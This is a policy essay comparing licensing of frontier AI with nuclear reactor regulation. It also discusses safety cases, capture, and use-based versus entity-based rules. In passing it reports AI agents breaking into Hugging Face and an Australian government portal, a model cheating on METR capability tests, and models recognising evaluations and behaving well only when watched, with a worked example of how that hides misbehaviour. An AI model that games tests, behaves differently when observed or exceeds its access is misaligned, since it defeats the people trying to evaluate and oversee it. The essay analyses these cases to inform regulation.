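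Benefits spill over as well. A model that helps to find a new antibiotic is worth far more to patients than to the company that sold access to it. A developer that captures only part of the benefit may build too little, and a rule that makes it pay for the harm without rewarding it for the wider benefit makes that worse. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) use this to argue for safety standards in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of an unpredictable verdict discourages innovation. When innovation is worth more to society than to the firm, it can therefore be better to assess firms' risks in advance and set standards accordingly. Their argument applies only if the standards are more predictable than the courts. A licence that an official could refuse on a hunch would discourage companies much as unpredictable verdicts do.

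When licensing delays a useful technology, nobody can name the people who die as a result, whereas newspapers can name the victims of a dangerous reactor that a regulator approved. The harm from delaying nuclear power can be large. A common estimate for coal-fired electricity in Europe is about 25 deaths from air pollution per terawatt-hour, against well under one for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal plants would cause around 200 deaths a year. Cleaner coal plants kill fewer people, and gas plants fewer still. When the NRC makes its finding of adequate protection, it does not consider pollution from the plant that would run in the reactor's place.

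It is unclear how many of these deaths were due to licensing, since companies cancelled many reactors that the NRC had not refused to license. But licensing added to the cost of building, and the loss from an unbuilt reactor lasts for decades if nobody builds it later. An AI review of a few months would do less damage, since people could keep using the previous model and would miss only the new one's improvements. The damage would grow if reviews became so long that companies gave up applying.

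## Reliance on the developer's own safety analysis

Deciding whether a delay is justified requires knowing how dangerous the reactor or model is, and the applicant usually knows most about that. The NRC could match a reactor vendor's knowledge only by designing the reactor a second time, so the applicant writes the safety analysis and the agency looks for flaws in it.

An AI developer holds the training data, the model's parameters and the test records, while outsiders see mainly what it chooses to publish. *Certified Safe*, the proposal modelled on aircraft certification, treats this imbalance as a reason to require approval, because a company that needs approval has to disclose what it knows. The argument works only if the regulator's staff can tell whether the company's account is true.

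### How the NRC checks an applicant's analysis

NRC reviewers work from a public manual, the Standard Review Plan, first issued in 1975. Its chapters follow those of the safety analysis report. For each topic, such as emergency cooling, it sets out what reviewers should examine, which criteria the plant should meet and what the staff must be able to conclude. An applicant may depart from the manual's methods but must explain how its approach satisfies the regulations. Applicants and reviewers therefore know in advance roughly what will be acceptable.

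If an answer is inadequate, the reviewer sends a request for additional information, and the applicant's written reply becomes part of the record on which the licence is based. Reviewers also audit calculations that the application only summarises. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, submitted about 12,000 pages and said it had made more than two million other pages available for audit. The agency's staff cannot read that much, so they concentrate on the parts that matter most for safety and redo some of the calculations.

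If a coolant pipe breaks, NRC rules require that the metal tubes around the fuel get no hotter than 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius), because very hot metal reacts fast with steam. If an applicant simulates this accident with its own computer program and reports 1,900 degrees, NRC staff can simulate the same accident at the same plant in TRACE, a program the agency maintains for modelling water and heat in a reactor. A result of 1,950 degrees would support the applicant's figure, while 2,300 would lead the staff to ask more questions.

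Two programs can agree because both contain the same mistake, so engineers also compare the programs with experiments. From the late 1970s until 1985, a government laboratory in Idaho deliberately let coolant escape from a small reactor built for the purpose and recorded what happened. Engineers can check whether a program reproduces those measurements before they rely on it for a full-size plant.

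These methods let reviewers find faults in a reactor before anyone builds it. In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, pointed out that in some accidents in NuScale's design, water containing too little boron could collect and then flow back into the core. Boron absorbs neutrons, so the returning water might restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design.

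Checking a safety analysis's conclusions is of little use if the numbers behind them are wrong. The NRC therefore has 18 quality-assurance criteria for how companies design, buy, build and test anything important to safety. Someone other than the designer must verify the design. Quality staff must be independent enough of cost and schedule to stop bad work. The criteria also apply to suppliers, such as valve makers.

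Everything the company submits to the NRC must be complete and accurate in every important respect. If the company discovers something with significant implications for public safety, it must inform the agency within two working days. The NRC can fine a company more than $300,000 a day for each violation, and anyone who knowingly lies to a federal agency also risks prison.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how the system can fail when an operator lies. In 2001 the NRC wanted operators of plants of that type to check for cracks around the nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy, assured the agency that its earlier inspections had been good enough, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back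 the coolant. FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and it paid $28 million. The NRC had the legal power to close the plant, but none of its inspectors had looked at the lid.

### Safety cases in Britain

British nuclear law leaves more of the safety argument to the operator. The operator writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the plant is safe enough for its intended use. The law requires the operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which in practice means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add, but it lets the operator choose how to do so. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses British nuclear sites, judges the safety case against published principles and can withhold consent at agreed stages, such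 as the first loading of fuel.

A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a person can check. An operator might claim that cooling will continue if the plant loses its outside power. It would argue that the plant has four emergency generators, any one of which is enough, and cite the record of monthly tests as evidence. A good assessor will accept the test record and ask what could disable all four generators at once.

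Relying on the developer's own safety analysis suits a technology that changes quickly, because the regulator does not have to write a detailed rule for each new design. It also depends more on the judgment of the people who review the analysis. In 2006 a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, with a second company as independent adviser, and both had missed the danger. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the work as paperwork to confirm it. A developer in a hurry to release a model would be tempted to do the same.

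### What AI developers write about their models

Frontier developers already produce several documents that resemble parts of a reactor application. Most have a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will adopt if a model reaches them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI launches a model, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy also relies on risk reports, which assess the company's models and protections together instead of one launch at a time.

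Outside testers then provide something like the NRC's confirmatory calculation. Britain's AI Security Institute and METR have both tested models from the leading developers. In September 2026 OpenAI went a step further and proposed that a safety case should come before the training of a frontier model. Set beside the reactor process, the arrangements in 2026 look like this:

| Step | Power reactor in the United States | Frontier AI model |
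|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The NRC | The developer, in its own framework |
| Writing the analysis | The applicant | The developer |
| Showing it to outsiders | Before construction and before operation | Usually at launch |
| Checking it independently | NRC staff, with the agency's own programs and legal access to records | Outside testers, if the developer gives them access |
| Deciding whether to go ahead | The NRC | Normally the developer |

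A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law is a start, but that penalty is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run.

A system card is weaker evidence than a safety analysis report, mainly because nobody can use it to repeat the work. It summarises results from the company's own tests of a model that outsiders can't inspect. It also tends to appear on launch day, too late for a reader who finds a gap to delay the release. Its claims are more credible when they go against the company's interest, so a statement that the model can break into well-defended networks deserves more belief than a statement that it is harmless.

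*Certified Safe* describes a possible fuller process. Before training, the company would estimate how the model's capabilities will develop and agree on security measures. During training, the regulator would list specific requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results line by line. The paper also recommends measuring the model's capabilities at checkpoints during training, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly.

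Such jumps are also a problem for OpenAI's proposal. Engineers can calculate the behaviour described in a reactor's safety case from the plant's drawings, but a safety case written before training has to cover a model whose abilities its developer can only forecast. The company could still argue convincingly about where the model will run, what it can connect to, who watches it and who can stop it.

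### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and that this approach was no longer good enough. The company practises what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. He thought frontier developers should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup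 and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he reasoned that developers work with far less redundancy than those facilities, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

Supporters of licensing can easily read too much into this. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* mentions regulation in its headline, but the article reports only that companies should model themselves on power plants. Robinson wrote that people needed to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. He was writing about the companies' culture and did not call for licensing.

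He did ask for two other changes, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes. He wants AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. He also wants researchers to develop new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. Nuclear engineers could help a great deal with the first request, since they know about backup systems, checklists and the independence of inspectors. They have no answer to the second, because nuclear equipment doesn't deliberately behave better during an inspection.

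The essay is the testimony of one departing employee, and the failures he cites were already public. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company could also point out that it had paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled a release after its researchers raised concerns.

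Still, the complaint exposes a gap in the documents Robinson used to oversee. A system card describes a model, so a reader of all 12 reports could have learned very little about the culture that Robinson considered broken, including whether the company was rushing, whether anyone could have stopped the launch, or whether the people checking the work reported to the people selling it. The NRC's quality-assurance criteria and its inspectors at each plant cover these matters.

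### Who has to prove what

Reliance on the developer's own safety analysis strengthens the case for a licence in one respect, because a licence puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a test costs $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a danger that would force the developer to delay its release, at a cost of $1 billion. The expected cost of running the test is $110 million. If the government can stop a release only by proving that the model is dangerous, a developer that cares only about profit will skip the test. If the developer can't release the model without showing the result, it has a reason to run the test, because never releasing the model would cost it more than $110 million.

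A law requiring the test would have the same effect without a licence, but the government would have to know which test to require. A licence has an advantage when only the developer knows where the danger might lie, because a reviewer who is not satisfied can keep asking questions and the applicant can't proceed until it answers them. However, the developer will look for tests it expects to pass.

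An honest test can still overlook a serious danger. *Certified Safe* describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937, mostly for children with sore throats. The company's laboratory had approved it after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. That reform worked because chemists already knew how to test for poison, and the first outside laboratory to test the elixir found it.

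A further argument for outside authority is that developers control the release of bad news about their systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about the activity of rogue agents. One OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Australia learned of it only after a delay. The delay need not mean concealment, because a company has to find an intrusion in its records before it can report it, but a government can hardly protect patients' data from an intrusion it hasn't heard about. A reporting duty with a short deadline would address this without a licence, as long as the penalty for missing the deadline was large enough for developers to take seriously. Licensing would certainly provide such a penalty, because the regulator could threaten to suspend the licence.

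### Tests that reviewers cannot yet trust

The same dependence is also the basis of the argument against a licence. If the reviewer has no validated way to check the applicant's claims, it can only repeat them with official approval, which the public may trust more than it trusted the company. *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments among the main obstacles to its own plan. New Lines Institute (2026) makes the wider point that language models have kept improving on benchmarks without comparable gains in real-world reliability or performance guarantees.

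In a safety case for an AI model, the developer might argue that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. Problems arose with all three arguments in 2026.

Even expert measurements of capability are uncertain. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model can complete 50% of the time. Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Counting cheating as success instead of failure raises the estimate. A law that required stricter review for models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, about a working week, would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under two of these scoring methods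 but not the third.

METR deserves credit for publishing all three figures. A developer submitting its own analysis could choose the most convenient one and defend it as reasonable. The NRC avoids this problem with cooling accidents by approving the calculation method before anyone knows what result it will produce for a particular plant. An AI regulator could likewise decide in advance how to treat cheating. That would make the figures comparable, though it wouldn't show which of them best predicts what the model can do for a determined criminal.

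The claim that safeguards would hold proved false in the attack on Hugging Face. An argument that a model would not misbehave depends on observing it in tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one OpenAI experiment, the rate of test awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Robinson warned in his essay that a model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently once people are using it.

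How much test recognition distorts the results depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 of 1,000 test runs if it recognised none of them as tests, but behaves perfectly in any run it does recognise. If it recognises 206 runs at random, testers will still see about eight cases of misbehaviour, and their estimate will be only slightly too low. But the runs that tempt a model to misbehave are often the most artificial, so they may be the easiest to recognise. If the 206 include all ten, testers will see no misbehaviour. A model might also recognise a test without giving any sign of it, so the true rate of recognition could be higher than the measured one.

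Reactor regulators rarely face this problem, because the physics of a reactor is far better understood than the inner workings of an AI model and doesn't change during an inspection. Their worst surprises come from things they left out of the analysis or from human actions.

Reviewers also need a written standard to check a developer's safety analysis against. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, called it a very stupid mistake to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields. He imagined hundreds of pages describing specific behaviours and acceptable rates of error for each use of an AI system. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, about artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across the board, quotes him and responds to his view. The Standard Review Plan provides a written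 standard of this kind. AI lacks one, so an official would have no basis for saying that a model fell short.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, argues that even the officials behind the American restrictions of June 2026 did not know what requirements a model had to meet. The commentary, which says its views are not OpenAI's, predicted that the government would refuse every request until somebody wrote a standard. That was too pessimistic, since Anthropic's models soon returned, but a company that wins approval without knowing why has learned little about how to make its next model safer.

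Regulators could still usefully license the controls around a model. They can check whether its test environment has a route to the internet, whether the staff who see an alert can halt a training run, and how many people can copy the model's parameters, all without understanding the model's reasoning. Network engineers and security inspectors know how to check these things, and a developer can't pass by training the model to behave well when observed. A competent reviewer with a diagram of OpenAI's network would have had a good chance of asking about the software store through which its agents reached the internet.

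Dependence on the developer's analysis is a stronger argument for licensing containment and security than for certifying a model's behaviour. The argument for certifying behaviour will strengthen only as fast as testers improve their methods. Until then, honest reviewers of a very capable model's behaviour would have to either refuse the model because nobody can show that it is safe, or approve it while stating how little they know.

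### Capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribes if the regulator comes to think as the companies do. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament described how this had happened before the Fukushima accident, which the commission called "profoundly manmade".

The commission found that the operator, TEPCO, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity to the plant. TEPCO didn't do the necessary work, and the regulators didn't force it to. The authorities also told operators that they didn't need to plan for a long total loss of power, then asked the operators to write the justification for leaving it out. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. It also had less expertise than TEPCO, so it struggled to challenge the company even when it wanted to.

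Fukushima Daiichi had all the licences it needed when the 2011 accident happened. The regulator had adopted the applicant's safety analysis as its own opinion, and that analysis gained authority each time the regulator renewed the plant's permission. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator, which was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, with a new one outside that ministry.

An AI regulator would start in a weaker position than Japan's nuclear regulator did. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, at salaries no agency can match. As of June 2026, Hyperdimensional's writer knew of nobody in the Trump administration with frontier AI experience. The government had hired a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee to run its AI testing centre, then dismissed them within days. The centre's remaining staff were reportedly under orders to stop work.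 Some of this may have changed since, but an agency in that condition could do little to assess a safety case.

Industry funding of a regulator is less of a problem than it looks, provided the companies can't control the money. Reactor owners pay for most of the NRC's budget through fees, but Congress sets that budget, and no owner can choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report.

### Evaluators, laboratories and candour

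In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI developers embed third-party evaluators in their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see the alerts, the arguments over launch dates and the tests that nobody wrote up. They could also observe a company's culture directly, so they would address Robinson's complaint about culture better than any published document.

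Evaluators at AI companies resemble the inspectors whom the NRC stations at every reactor. Those inspectors work for the NRC, can go nearly anywhere on the site without asking, and must move on after seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Evaluators under a voluntary arrangement might have none of these protections. Their independence depends largely on who chooses them, whether the company can end their contract, and whether they can report their findings to the government or the public without permission. At the White House on 29 September 2026, the leading companies also promised internal controls and outside analysts. The Straits Times describes those promises as self-regulation in place of government rules, so a company could later withdraw or narrow them.

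Public laboratories would let a regulator assess safety independently of the developer. The NRC relies heavily on national laboratories, whose engineers wrote some of its accident simulation programs and ran the experiments on which they are based. The AI Security Institute is the closest counterpart for AI, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models. A public laboratory would need its own computing power, the legal right to examine a model before release, and enough staff to invent tests that the developer hasn't seen. Secret tests matter more for AI than for nuclear engineering because a developer can train a model on any test it knows about.

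Hatz reports that several researchers favour having private auditors check a company's management and security under public supervision, while a public body carries out the evaluations that matter most for safety. This would assign the scarce experts to the applicant's claims that are hardest to check. But it would leave security, where the July attack began, to auditors who may want the company to hire them again, so the public supervision would have to be rigorous.

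The last remedy is a duty of candour, which would oblige developers to report bad news without being asked. California's law already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Its definition of an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it might well exclude an agent getting into a foreign government's website. A rule closer to the NRC's would cover anything with significant implications for public safety and require a report within two working days.

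Employees need protection as well, because they often learn of a problem before their company admits it. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, since safety staff handle secrets that would help an attacker. But colleagues deciding whether to call a regulator will remember them. The law would have to state which official an employee may tell, and that telling them is never a breach of confidence. Federal law already protects nuclear workers who take a safety concern to the NRC. Even so, nobody at Davis-Besse told the agency in time that the reactor lid inspections had been inadequate.

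## The case that AI is closer to general-purpose software

Engineers can finish a power reactor's safety analysis because the reactor has one purpose, making heat to turn a turbine, and trained operators run it at one site. After seventy years, the many ways it can go wrong are familiar, and nearly all the serious ones end with radioactive material getting out. Inspectors don't have to consider how customers use the electricity.

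Nobody could list every use of the model behind a chatbot. The same model may draft a will, correct homework, find a bug in a bank's software and explain how a virus enters a cell. Whether an answer causes harm depends on who asked for it, what they do with it and what defences they meet. Critics of licensing therefore class AI with spreadsheets, web browsers and programming languages, which governments do not license. If someone hides losses in a spreadsheet, the law punishes that person for fraud.

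If a model's uses can be safe or unsafe but the model itself cannot, an authority asked to approve the model has no definite question to answer. A critic can make this objection while accepting that few companies build frontier models, that an accident could be catastrophic and that the public would bear the harm.

### Harm depends on context

The best-known version of this argument is in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or file. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails aimed at a particular person. But the email itself is ordinary. It might say that a project is due today and ask the reader to open the attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model isn't given, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would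 have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

Suppose people ask a model for 100 million letters a month, and 100,000 of them are for phishing. If the model can't distinguish these from the rest, refusing any share of the requests stops only the same share of the phishing. Stopping half of it would mean refusing 50 million requests, all but 50,000 of them honest. An email filter at the receiving end is much more accurate because it can use the link, the sender's address and the fact that a thousand other people got the same message.

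Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology. They argue that information about pathogens is already online, and that the hard parts of building a weapon are getting the materials, growing the cells and spreading the pathogen. Most questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions. Similarly, a model that produced only true statements would still be useful to a propagandist. Research on vaccine hesitancy found that true but misleading posts increased it about 50 times as much as false ones did.

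They conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use a model's answers, and that testing should warn defenders what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than ask whether anyone can misuse a model, since someone always can. They want outsiders to run these tests, because a developer that builds the best possible attack with its own model learns only that the product it is about to sell is dangerous.

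People who cite the essay often leave out its limits. It makes an exception for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. It is also mainly about misuse, which does not include a model acting against its developer's wishes, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument applies less strongly to accidents.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the same two authors for Columbia University's Knight Institute, makes the wider argument. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but spread slowly through organisations that kept control of them. They argue that companies will have to prove a system in small jobs before they trust it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it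 down long before giving it a factory to run.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the right comparison for accidents with otherwise harmless AI is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not power stations, because the harm from a badly run power station falls mostly on the country that has it. Each government therefore has its own reasons to insist on safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument badly, since an accident in one company's test environment harmed another company, and agents from the same developer got into a government portal in Australia.

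*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI was abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market. The paper gives three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on harm that people expect but haven't seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Different kinds of AI regulation vary a good deal by this test.

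| Mark | Licence to release a model, passed by Congress | US restrictions on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Binding security rules for a developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts before the harm | Yes | Yes | Partly, since one such attack has happened |
| Restricts people not responsible | Yes for misuse, no for accidents | Yes | No |
| Bypasses normal lawmaking | No | Yes, the executive acted alone | No |

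By their own criteria, then, a statutory licence is less extraordinary than what Washington has already done without one.

Critics of licensing fear that it would expand. They argue that it could keep a capability out of circulation for a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, then approve each release, and perhaps control where researchers may travel. The critics ask advocates to say in advance where they would stop, a fair demand that many of the proposals don't meet.

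Those who compare AI to general-purpose software also point to encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, wanted a back door into private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking. Dynamite, which they also mention, is a less helpful example for them because its usefulness has not kept it free of licensing. Miners and builders use explosives every day, yet an American company needs a federal licence to make or sell them.

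Instead of restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. Software companies already pay outsiders to report flaws and use automated tools called fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them, but defenders gained more than attackers because they know their own systems. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

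Resilience has a large advantage over any American licence because it also protects against Chinese and French models, but it is slow to build. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that Washington has done little about it. A hospital may take years to replace old software, while downloadable models trail the leading ones by months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time, so they disagree with moderate supporters of licensing mainly about whether anyone should have the power to block a release.

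### A line that nuclear law can draw

Others argue that nuclear rules of any kind don't suit a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work because a chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few people can get. AI has no equivalent, since chips are only one ingredient and anyone can copy knowledge. The article is mostly about weapons and treaties, so much of it doesn't address power-plant licensing.

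*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) draws a distinction between nuclear power and AI that also applies to licensing. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so inspectors know which activities to forbid. Peaceful and harmful uses of AI can't be separated in this way. A system that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, so an AI licence couldn't simply ban the dangerous process and permit the rest.

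Neither article rules out checks before release. AI Frontiers recommends existing bodies as models, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone sells it. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments consider requiring rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before a company deploys an advanced system. This requirement would amount to licensing if a regulator could block a release after a bad assessment.

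### Rules for uses

The usual alternative to licensing is use-based regulation, which places duties on whoever uses AI for a particular purpose, but not on the model or its maker. This approach is already common. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that regulators applied existing rules to prediction software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Many recent state laws concern a single use, such as Illinois's law against discriminatory AI in hiring.

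The FDA treats software that diagnoses disease as a medical device. A company selling a program that looks for tumours in X-rays has to show how often the program misses one, usually before the first sale. These rules mostly don't apply to a general chatbot unless its maker markets it for diagnosis or treatment.

A lender that rejects an applicant must be able to give specific reasons. A bank that used a language model to decide on loans and could not explain its rejections would break the law, however accurate the model was, but the model's developer would have no duty to explain them.

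Mandatory standards limit what can connect to the control systems of the high-voltage grid. A power company that wanted a language model to run a reactor's safety system would need the NRC's approval, and would be unlikely to get it.

Use-based rules can therefore be as strict as any licence, and some are licences. Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example is self-driving cars. They credit the threat of losing a licence with keeping companies careful, and say that the revocation of Cruise's licence was a big part of why it fell behind its safer rival Waymo. They oppose licensing AI models, but not licensing the cars that use them.

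Rules on how AI is used can also cover too much. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required larger companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment if their AI made decisions that materially affected access to jobs, loans, insurance or schooling. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked at the White House, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A rule that covered only a handful of AI companies would not have applied to that employer.

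Criminal use is a larger gap, because hospitals and banks answer to regulators but people planning attacks do not seek permission to use AI.

### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer asks a licensing authority to approve a model that writes code, answers biology questions and drafts letters. The authority has to decide whether the model is safe enough.

Suppose a competent programmer leaves a serious flaw in 1 program out of 200, and an AI model does so in 1 out of 100. The difference hardly matters for a hobby website. For an insulin pump, the model's rate looks unacceptable on its own, but if the manufacturer's tests catch nine flaws in ten, only 1 program in 1,000 reaches patients with a flaw, which is better than the programmer's unchecked work. Whether the model is safe enough for the pump therefore depends on the manufacturer's tests, which the reviewer of the model has never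 seen.

Context matters in biology too, but it doesn't remove the risk from the model. Suppose that a trained biologist trying to make a dangerous pathogen would succeed 2 percent of the time with the internet alone and 3 percent with the model. If 100 people tried over the years, the model would add one expected success. Careful screening of DNA orders might stop nine attempts in ten, cutting that to 0.1. If each success killed a million people, the model would still add 100,000 expected deaths. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that screening would prevent most of the harm, but limiting the information about pathogens that the model gives strangers would still be worthwhile.

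Letters are the easiest case. Whether a model's letters are safe depends almost entirely on factors outside the model, so the reviewer could reasonably leave the matter to email filters and the police.

| Use | What "safe enough" could mean | What it depends on outside the model | Best placed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for products | Fewer flaws than a programmer's work, after testing | The tests, and what the product does | The product's regulator |
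| Code for hacking | The model can't break into well-defended networks, or only vetted users can ask it to | How fast defenders fix flaws | Whoever can examine the model before release |
| Biology | Little increase in anyone's chance of making a pathogen | Screening of DNA orders, access to laboratories | Both of the above, and DNA suppliers |
| Letters | No special standard | Email filters and fraud law | Email providers and the police |

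Licensing a general-purpose AI model as a whole would not show whether it is suitable for use in an insulin pump, though the licence might sound like an endorsement. Refusing the licence because of the model's biological capabilities would also prevent everyone from using it to write code and letters.

However, a licence can carry conditions, as the NRC's reactor licences do. An AI authority could approve this model on condition that only vetted laboratories get its full answers on pathogens. OpenAI already limits access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities in a similar way. Such conditions work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once people can download the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards with some further training, which Klyman and Piliero describe as easy and cheap. The authority can therefore only approve or refuse an open-weight release.

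Judging the uses one by one would also miss harms that come from combining them. A model that writes code and letters could read an employee's social media posts, compose a convincing email, take over the employee's account and hide the evidence. A reviewer could approve letters and code separately and never test that combination. Narayanan and Kapoor say testers should look for almost exactly this chain, so their own approach needs somebody to examine the whole model.

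### Abilities that come before any use

Some dangers of an AI model exist before anyone has chosen a use for it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives deception as an example. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will usually have no way to notice and may be its victims, so a rule telling them to be careful would make little sense.

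*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. The insulin pump and the pathogen both fit that view.

The July attack counts against the argument that a system must prove itself in small jobs before anyone trusts it with large ones. The model responsible for most of the attack had no customers and was still in testing, which is supposed to expose unreliable systems without causing harm. But the attack also partly supports the software view, because better defences at Hugging Face would have stopped the agents, as they would have stopped human attackers using the same flaws.

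The model's abilities mattered, as did OpenAI's network, response to alerts and decision to keep testing. A rule about models would have covered only the model's abilities, and a rule about uses would have covered none of these factors.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which the law applies to a developer because of its characteristics and covers all its risky activities. Their sample wording would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

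One argument for supervising frontier AI developers, rather than approving each model, rests on a comparison between drug companies and banks. A pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, so it makes sense for regulators to approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's own controls fail, so the law supervises the bank. On this view, frontier AI is more like banking because developers keep changing their models and have to defend them against new attacks every day.

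A company can also create dangers that no rule about models would cover. It might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent both. Two models that are harmless separately might be dangerous together if one can explain how to make a weapon and the other can act on its own.

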